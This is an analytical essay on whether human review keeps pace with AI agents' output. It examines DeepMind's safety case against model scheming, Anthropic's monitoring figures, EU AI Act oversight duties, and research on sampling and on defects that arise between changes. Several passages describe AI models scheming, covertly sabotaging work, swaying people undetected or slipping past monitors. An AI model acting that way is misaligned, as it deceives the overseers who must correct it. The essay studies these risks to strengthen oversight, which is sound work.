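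Laycock wants engineers to understand "systems, not diffs" (a diff lists the lines a change adds or removes). Comprehension audits test roughly that, so a company that stopped reading every change could use them to find out whether its engineers still understood the system. It would also need to randomly check some changes that nobody considered exceptional, since a dangerous change can look routine.

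## What do safety cases and laws assume about human review?

A company that stops reading every change should check whether its safety argument still assumes that somebody does. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The case depends on human supervision but doesn't describe that supervision.

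The argument has two steps. First, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it both had basic *situational awareness* (knowing enough about its own circumstances to exploit them) and could act as covertly as the most skilled people. Second, Gemini's results on test tasks showed that it lacked at least one of these abilities.

The first step involves human review. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. To do either under similar supervision, a model would therefore need to be as stealthy as those employees.

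### The objection about volume and speed

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case. The paper sets out three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. The second challenges the safety case's reliance on human oversight. AI systems can act faster than employees and on a larger scale, and they can produce more than people can realistically review. Copies of one model may also all fail in the same way. The reviewers doubt that review capacity will grow with output, because companies save money by supervising less.

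How much stealth a model needs depends on how much of its work people read. Suppose colleagues read everything an employee writes and notice 60 per cent of harmful changes. A harmful change that the employee makes no effort to hide will get through 40 per cent of the time. If the same colleagues read only 15 per cent of an agent's changes, an equally obvious one will get through 91 per cent of the time. Testing the model can't reveal this difference, because it comes from the reviewers' workload.

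DeepMind had not published the details needed to work out that difference for Gemini. According to Barrett and colleagues, the safety case doesn't specify who reviews what, how quickly they can intervene or how many copies of the model run at once. It isn't clear whether "internal deployment" means a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

DeepMind had anticipated much of the objection. It had listed several possible weaknesses: people might trust AI more than colleagues, companies might supervise it less to save money, and it might act much faster and on a larger scale. DeepMind considered these weaknesses important but expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues reply that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They gave DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text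 of their paper doesn't report any further response.

The objection about volume is stronger than some of the examples that accompany it. Two of them, Knight Capital's faulty trading software and the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, were accidents, so they don't show how often a saboteur would get past ordinary checks. Knight's loss of $460 million also falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeded that threshold, which refutes DeepMind's premise, as worded, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

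Better evidence comes from one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected. These people oversaw the models poorly even though they had no long queue of outputs to review.

Barrett and colleagues weren't sure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or meant it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision and praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

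### A billion decisions and 50 transcripts

Anthropic has published more about how it supervises agents at work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive had called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The figures below come from a Chinese technology news site, in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

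| When | Who or what checks | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Before an agent acts | An automated monitor, which can block the action | Blocked about 0.002% of more than 1 billion agent decisions in August 2026 |
| After an agent has acted | An automated monitor, which flags records for a closer look | Flags about 100,000 transcripts a week |
| After the second monitor has flagged a transcript | People, who see the highest-priority cases | About 50 transcripts a week |

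People therefore review about one flagged transcript in 2,000. At ten minutes each, 50 transcripts take just over eight hours a week. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 800 people working 20 hours a week each.

This may be a sensible way to use people's time if the monitors rank cases well. But by reading 50 priority cases, Anthropic learns little about the other 99,950 and nothing about transcripts that the monitor failed to flag. If staff also read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week and found nothing wrong for a year, they could rule out that more than about 0.1 per cent of that year's unflagged transcripts were bad, assuming they noticed every problem.

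The small share of blocked actions, roughly 20,000 in August, is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's agents may rarely attempt anything dangerous, or the monitor may miss most of the dangerous actions they attempt. Only a test of the monitor can distinguish these explanations.

The need for supervision is also growing. By August, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At that level, the AI does most of a task from general instructions and the person only supervises. (Claude models made these ratings, so they may share a bias.)

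Anthropic's safety argument depends partly on these checks. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, the conclusion weakens to "somewhat likely". An appendix describes the monitoring, including evaluations of the automated monitor that works after the event. It lists pull request reviews, isolated test environments and automatic classifiers among the measures that can block harm.

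Pull request review can block a harmful change only if the change has to wait for it. In its account of how it uses Claude, Anthropic predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This happens if unreviewed code has to wait, but at the company that He and colleagues followed, a growing share of code didn't wait for human review. Anyone who counts human review as a barrier in a safety argument should therefore state what happens to a change when nobody has time to read it.

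### What an outside reviewer could check

METR's October review covered the part of the *Risk Report* that contains this argument. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the report itself, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described but couldn't test the monitors or find out how carefully staff read flagged transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

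Access to raw records can expose problems that a written report would not. Anthropic's first search for cases of unauthorised access relied on an AI agent, partly because there was so much to search. It missed a set of transcripts containing a further case. Anthropic found the set while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Someone who reviewed only a written account of the search would probably not have known the set existed.

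Anthropic plans to give such access to evaluators from several outside organisations, who would check its safety practices and track figures like those it published in September. Jurkovic and colleagues began their work before that plan and expect future reviews to have different terms.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest what such evaluators could measure. They define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They measure capacity separately, because a company with enough reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money. Naito's inequality would show no shortage at such a company, since it compares the workload only with available reviewer time.

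Of their 14 metrics, six are especially useful for judging whether human oversight is working:

| What the company would measure | What it would add to a safety argument | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How its researchers divide their time | How much time people really spend on oversight | Among the easiest |
| Which actions agents may take without approval | Where nobody checks in advance | Among the easiest |
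| How far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions | Which decisions need the most scrutiny | Among the easiest |
| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research | How much oversight the work needs | Somewhat harder |
| How often its safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research | A detection probability | Hard, because it needs a realistic copy of the company's systems |
| Defects in AI-produced work, grouped by how much oversight it received | Whether more review means fewer defects | Hard, because the company must track work long after review |

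The last two would add most to an argument about review, but they require the most work and have weaknesses. A sabotage test measures detection only for the kinds of sabotage that testers try. Defect records could mislead if the company reviews its riskiest work most carefully, since that work might still contain more defects than routine work that nobody read. Assigning some work to closer review at random would solve this problem.

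Chan and colleagues also see ways for AI to narrow the gap. Agents leave much fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which employees wouldn't accept. But fuller records take longer to read, so they help only if the monitoring tools work well.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. Most coding agents are not in this category. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

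The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee, sets a minimum time per decision or a sample size, or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Article 14 comes closest to a staffing rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

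Suppose a company appoints one trained person, with a stop button, to oversee a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day. That person has under three seconds per decision in an eight-hour day. A regulator could reasonably conclude that this isn't effective oversight, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. But neither the company nor the regulator can look up the workload at which the company would break the law.

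Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a single workload for all overseers. Checking a medical scan takes a different amount of time from checking a job application, and a system may need only occasional human attention if its other safeguards are strong. But the law could require each company to choose a workload, justify it and record how many errors its overseers catch.

Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers had randomly assigned Claude Code to favour particular options, and the analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time. Such choices often have more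 than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the analysts rarely disagreed with it, even though they were free to, as Article 14 requires overseers to be.

In *Approval is not oversight* (2026), the software vendor Unless makes a similar complaint about company policies. It argues that keeping "a human in the loop" usually means that the system requests approval before it acts and a person clicks yes. The vendor prefers limits that people set in advance and the system enforces. These limits don't depend on anyone's attention on a busy day, though someone still has to choose them well.

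The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 in most cases. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

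### A safety argument that rests on a sample

A company can make its assumptions about review explicit. Suppose the software company wants its agents to change internal reporting tools without a person reading every change. A fault there gives staff a wrong figure, which they can correct, so a limit on the rate of faults may be enough. The agents submit 200 of these changes a day, and the company can tolerate faults in 2 per cent of them. (All the numbers are invented.)

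| Part of the argument | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 2% of the agents' changes to these tools contain a fault that careful review would reject |
| Scope | Internal reporting tools only, with no access to payments, customer data or permissions |
| Sampling plan | Over 24 working days, a computer picks 600 submitted changes at random from a complete log, and reviewers find no faults |
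| Detection probability | Reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted faults without knowing which changes contain them; the company assumes 50% to be cautious |
| Expiry date | Eight working days after the last check |
| What would overturn it | A confirmed fault in the sample, a new model, a wider range of tasks, a change missing from the log, or a drop in the share of planted faults caught |

If a check has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a fault, 600 clean verdicts provide as much evidence as 300 perfect checks, so the zero-failure bound on the fault rate is about 1 per cent. The checks are on average 12 working days old when sampling ends. If the company allows for the fault rate rising by 0.05 percentage points each working day, the bound on the last day of sampling is 1.6 per cent. It reaches the 2 per cent limit eight working days later, though the company could keep the argument valid by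 continuing to sample.

The sampling bound has a 5 per cent chance of error. Reviewers whose true catch rate is only half would also have about a 3 per cent chance of catching 60 or more of the 100 planted faults. Together these chances come to about 8 per cent, so the company should claim about 92 per cent confidence, not 95. A single confirmed fault among the 600 changes would raise the final bound to about 2.2 per cent, and the claim would no longer hold.

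The argument still allows up to four faulty changes a day, so it would be no use for the payment system, where one fault could do serious damage. The company would also need to show that its planted faults resemble the agents' real ones. But an outside assessor can see what evidence the argument depends on and when to stop relying on the argument.

DeepMind's case has a clear claim and a list of doubts, but no plan for sampling Gemini's work and no measured detection probability for the people supposed to supervise it. Barrett and colleagues also asked how long the case was meant to last and what behaviour would invalidate it. This is an awkward question for DeepMind because the case relies on Gemini lacking some abilities, such as situational awareness, that also make a model more useful, so the company is likely to keep improving them.

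Anthropic has published more of the parts, including claims, the period they cover, a list of limitations and figures on human review. It also found that people caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but they were paid testers using Claude Code, not the staff who read its flagged transcripts. Those staff see the highest-priority cases, which can't replace a random sample. Anthropic could estimate how likely the staff are to catch a problem by planting a few transcripts with known problems among the 50 they receive each week.

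## Is output too large to review as damaging as superhuman ability?

Suppose an assessor has until this evening to decide whether two pieces of software are safe. One is two million lines of ordinary code, which agents wrote as 10,000 scripts of 200 lines each. The other is two thousand lines of encryption code that no assessor can follow. At a careful pace, one reviewer would need 1,667 working days to read the ordinary code. The same reviewer could read the encryption code in two days but still wouldn't know whether it was secure.

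Nobody has grounds this evening to call either piece of software safe, because nobody has judged either one. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, and their argument applies whether the approver lacked the time or the ability to understand the work. They also expect volume to overwhelm oversight before superhuman ability does, so unread output may be the more urgent problem.

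With more time or money, the assessor can make progress on the ordinary code but not on the encryption code:

| | Two million ordinary lines | Two thousand lines nobody can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | 17 working days for 100 reviewers | Two days for one reviewer, but no verdict |
| Ruling out faults in 1% of the scripts | 299 random scripts, or about 50 days for one reviewer | Reading a sample gives no verdict either |
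| Grading an AI reviewer | People check a sample of its verdicts | People can't tell which verdicts are right |
| Settling a dispute between two AI reviewers | An engineer reads the script and decides | An engineer can't tell which one is right |

(The sampling figure assumes that reviewers notice every fault.)

The right-hand column is slightly too pessimistic. People can run the encryption code, and if they can state exactly what it should do, a proof checker may be able to confirm that it does. Some researchers also have two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments in which judges were more accurate after such a debate than after questioning a single model that defended the wrong answer half the time. But the judge still has to follow enough of the argument to see which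 model is right.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to multiple-choice questions. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of Sonnet's right answers unchanged and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the right answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. The difference on the harder exam could be chance, but Haiku showed no sign of being able to tell right answers from wrong ones there. Collecting thousands more verdicts of that kind wouldn't help an assessor.

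### Can enough ordinary thinking become extraordinary?

Another argument for treating the two problems alike is that enough ordinary work might achieve what no person could. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass people, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A *speed superintelligence* does what a person does, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* combines many smaller minds and is especially good at work they can divide up. A *quality superintelligence* does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things other animals can't.

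A company's many fast agents are a modest version of speed and collective superintelligence, the first two of Bostrom's three kinds. According to the guide, Bostrom thought that the three kinds differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others. If so, a large quantity of ordinary AI research could produce a system that nobody understands. This is a good reason to worry about volume in AI research in particular, but it doesn't make the ordinary research itself impossible to judge.

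Factored cognition is the idea that many people or models can solve difficult problems together, each working on a small piece without knowing the big picture. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, explains it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate tasks to 100 very fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can delegate to another 100, and so on. After three rounds, about a million copies have done 250,000 hours of work. That is more than a century for one full-time worker, although no copy has thought for longer than 15 minutes. The researcher Paul Christiano made a version of this central to an approach to AI alignment, in which a model learns to imitate people's work on small tasks and developers then combine many such steps.

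If factored cognition works, enough human-level work can add up to superhuman results, which supports the claim that excessive volume and superhuman ability are equivalent problems. But assessors could divide up the review in the same way, which weakens that claim. Much depends on whether the work can be split up. *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that groups far exceed individuals only on tasks that break into many parallel, human-sized pieces. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

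Nobody can test that claim about physicists, and it concerns inventing a theory, not checking one. Many physicists who could never have invented general relativity can follow it. A system could therefore have superhuman ability and still produce results that people can judge.

A question in the online discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* challenges the distinction between speed and quality. A person could carry out any computer's calculations by hand, though extremely slowly, so a quality superintelligence may just be a very fast one. If so, every quality gap would be a shortage of time. But someone who spent ten thousand years doing a model's arithmetic by hand would get the model's answer without understanding any better whether it was right. An assessor needs time to understand the output, and for some outputs no amount of time may be enough.

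Researchers have also used the term "scalable oversight" for both problems. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, supervising systems that may outperform us. The first describes a shortage of supervision, which is close to a quantity gap, and the second is closer to a quality gap. Bodkin and colleagues say that the field started out expecting AI output beyond human comprehension, but that expectation isn't in the 2016 definition they quote. However, that definition is about training, so it offers little guidance on reviewing millions of lines of finished code.

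### Four conditions

A quantity gap is the milder problem as long as four conditions hold:

- Reviewers can judge each output by itself.
- Harm adds up one output at a time, so that a few bad outputs do only a little harm.
- The outputs that reviewers check represent the rest.
- Someone can still undo the harm by the time a reviewer finds it.

Ten thousand unrelated scripts that produce internal reports would probably meet all four, but two million lines of code that make up a single payment system would not.

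### Defects that no single output contains

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of two changes that are each correct but fail together. Two agents start from the same program, which looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price looked up, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when it changes a price. The other agent, which can't see this work, adds a function that changes many prices at once directly in the database. After the company merges both changes, someone uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80. Customers still see 100, because the new function didn't delete the cached copy.

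An engineer who reads only one of the two pull requests will find nothing wrong with it, however carefully they read. With 34 reviewers, the software company could read every line its agents write and still miss this defect, unless someone considered the two changes together.

It is unclear how common such clashes are. Xia and colleagues designed some tasks to produce them, using 12 real functions from Django, a set of tools for making websites. A script changed a function, for instance by renaming it or requiring an extra input, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. The two changes merged without a conflict warning, but the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the researchers instead had models redo 417 pairs of real Django changes, only one of 834 runs produced a clash.

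This is reassuring about reviewed code, but people had already reviewed the original changes and may have removed conflicts between them, so the result doesn't show how often agents' changes would clash if nobody had time to review them. Xia and colleagues say that measuring this would require records of agents' work from before review.

Random sampling is much worse at finding such defects. The table assumes that the company's agents have submitted 2,000 pull requests in ten days and that its reviewers read 300 of them at random:

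| Pull requests that a reviewer must see to notice the defect | Chance that the sample includes them all |
|---|---|
| One | 15% |
| Two | 2.2% |
| Three | 0.3% |

A sample of this size will very probably include at least one of 20 pull requests that are each bad by themselves. If the 20 are fine individually but form ten pairs that clash, the sample has about a 20 per cent chance of including both halves of at least one pair, and a reviewer would still have to compare the two. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against faults within pull requests, but very weak evidence against clashes between them.

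Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, because 2,000 pull requests make nearly two million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three. Doubling the number of pull requests doubles the reading but quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, so a company can narrow the search. Xia and colleagues started with 234,270 pairs from 685 pull requests and looked further at only 4,262 pairs in which both changes edited the same file. But changes to different files can also clash. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a change can cause faults in other parts of a program that depend on it, where someone reading only the changed lines won't see them.

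Computers can search for some of these defects directly. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) looks for circular dependencies, in which one part of a program relies on a second, the second on a third, and the third on the first. Each link may look sensible to the person who approves it, but the definition is exact, so software can search a program of any length for these loops. To catch the clashing prices, the company could run an automatic test that changes a price in every possible way and then looks it up, but somebody has to think of that test first.

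Finding a clash is also easier than fixing it. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents each wrote half of a program for handling students' scores. One stored the students, courses and scores as lists, while the other stored them as look-up tables. A detection tool correctly reported all three mismatches. A third agent then combined the halves. Its version passed 30 of 31 tests when it had the full description of what the program should do, but only two when it had the list of conflicts without the full description. This is one small program, but it suggests that whoever repairs such a clash needs to know what the whole program should do.

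### Dividing a document among reviewers

If reviewers miss defects between outputs because each sees only a part, an AI reviewer that can read everything at once should do better. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tested this on four long documents, including a contract and the specification of a medical platform. Each contained four planted contradictions between distant sections. In the contract, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another gave a Tokyo court exclusive power over disputes about ending the agreement. Either clause would seem normal by itself.

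Ten AI models reviewed the documents in two ways. In one, a single copy of the model read the whole document. In the other, five copies each reviewed different sections without knowing that the others existed, and the system combined their reviews into one report. Nine of the models missed 21 to 38 per cent of the contradictions when one copy read everything, and 74 to 100 per cent when five copies divided the work. (The tenth missed almost all of them either way.)

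In these runs, the instructions to the five copies named sections that didn't match the real documents, so the copies may have been confused. Fukui therefore repeated the test on two of the documents with correct instructions, using Claude Opus 4.7. Detection still fell from 87.5 per cent with one copy to 15 per cent with five.

A large drop was almost inevitable, since Fukui generally gave the two halves of a contradiction to different copies and didn't tell them to look for conflicts with other sections. A better system might have each copy list every obligation it finds, then compare the lists. Fukui concludes that better models won't solve the problem, but the experiment shows this only for systems that divide the work this crudely. With only 16 planted contradictions, the exact percentages matter less than the size of the drop.

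The human reviewers of a large program are in a similar position to Fukui's five copies, although they can talk to each other. Their combined approvals can look like a judgement of the whole program when nobody has made one. If a defect depends on more material than any person or model can consider together, and nobody knows what to search for, the quantity gap has in practice become a quality gap, because extra reviewers would each understand their own part but nobody could tell whether the whole program was safe.

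### Judging a long argument in small steps

Reviewers might avoid this by breaking a judgement about the whole into small questions whose answers together settle it. Ought (2020) tested this on film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a full review by the critic Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Other people then each judged one step of the argument without seeing the rest. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

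At the best settings, this method accepted 11 of 49 claims, and ten of those were true. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and with other settings only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. People also disagreed widely about the same step.

Some of the mistakes happened because the evidence was spread throughout the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, such as a mention that one of the group had finished college, but they were hard to fit into a short quotation. Someone who judges one step can't easily notice the evidence it leaves out.

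The experiment was small and exploratory, and film criticism suits it poorly because so much depends on tone. Zhang and colleagues ask more generally when small checks are enough. In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks some of them at random. Listing the requirements turns a relation between two sessions into a single item that a person can judge. If reviewers could list every way in which two million lines of code might conflict, they could use ordinary sampling again.

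But one conflict makes the claim false, and a single conflict is hard to find by sampling. To rule out one failure among 100 requirements, the organiser needs 299 clean checks, as for any 1 per cent defect rate. If the organiser does only 90 per cent of checks correctly, the number rises to 332. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker, since it takes 200 checks and leaves about a 1 per cent chance of missing the conflict if the organiser's mistakes are unrelated.

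Small checks work far better on some mathematical claims. Suppose an AI multiplies two large square tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the result is C. To check, a person picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by that result, and compares the answer with C times r. The two always match if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if any number in C is wrong. A wrong C therefore has at most a one in 32 chance of passing five checks, each with a new random column. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a billion steps, while five checks take about 15 million.

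Zhang and colleagues show that dividing the work like this can be safer than one complete check. They assume that a person would do the full multiplication correctly 93.8 per cent of the time, so a wrong answer could get through up to 6.2 per cent of the time. Five small checks reduce this limit to 3.3 per cent, because each is easier to do correctly. However, a true claim has to pass all five, and the method guarantees only a 91.1 per cent chance that it will. These figures depend on how difficult the researchers assumed each task to be, and they tested none of this on people.

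The check on the multiplication works because a single wrong number makes at least half of all possible checks fail, whereas a clash in a conference schedule violates only one requirement on the list. Most faults in code, contracts and research are probably more like the clash. Reviewers of such work also need a complete list of requirements, because random checks will never find a breach of a requirement that nobody listed.

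### When harm builds up, hides or can't wait

If a single output could cause a disaster, a low defect rate isn't enough, and reviewers have to check nearly everything. A company that just has more output than it can review could in principle pay for that much checking, however expensive it was, but no amount of money would let it check code that nobody can follow.

Small faults can also make one another worse. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models build programs in stages, adding features to their own earlier code. One program at first searched only Python files and later had to handle five other programming languages. An agent that built its first version around Python alone would have no trouble at first but would have to rewrite much of the code later.

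Orlanski and colleagues found that the share of each program's complexity concentrated in already complicated functions rose in 77 per cent of runs. Such concentration makes code harder to change. By the end, a stage cost on average 2.2 times as much as the first, and agents were less likely to get even the basic features right, though later stages may also have been harder in themselves. Telling agents to write cleaner code gave them a better start but didn't slow the decline.

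Nobody reviewed the code between stages, so the experiment doesn't show that a human reviewer would have let this happen. But a reviewer who judges each change separately could reasonably approve adding ten lines to a long function every time. The defect rate would look steady while the program became harder to repair. Here too, software can measure the trend across the whole program, and a company could require a redesign when the measurement passes a limit.

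A sample may not represent the rest of the output, because the agents' work has changed or the reviewers picked the easy cases. The reviewers' verdicts are still true of the outputs they read, and the company can correct the mistake by drawing a new sample. A new sample doesn't help with a quality gap. People may test a model on problems they can solve and then rely on it for problems they can't, but every sample they can mark leaves out the outputs they most need to know about.

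If nobody can undo the harm by the time a reviewer finds it, a correct verdict helps only with later outputs. The company can hold back risky outputs until someone has reviewed them, but this slows it down. Holding back the encryption code wouldn't help unless someone used the delay to find another way of checking it. Delay alone wouldn't catch the clashing price changes either, because reviewers with an extra week would still approve both if they read each pull request by itself.
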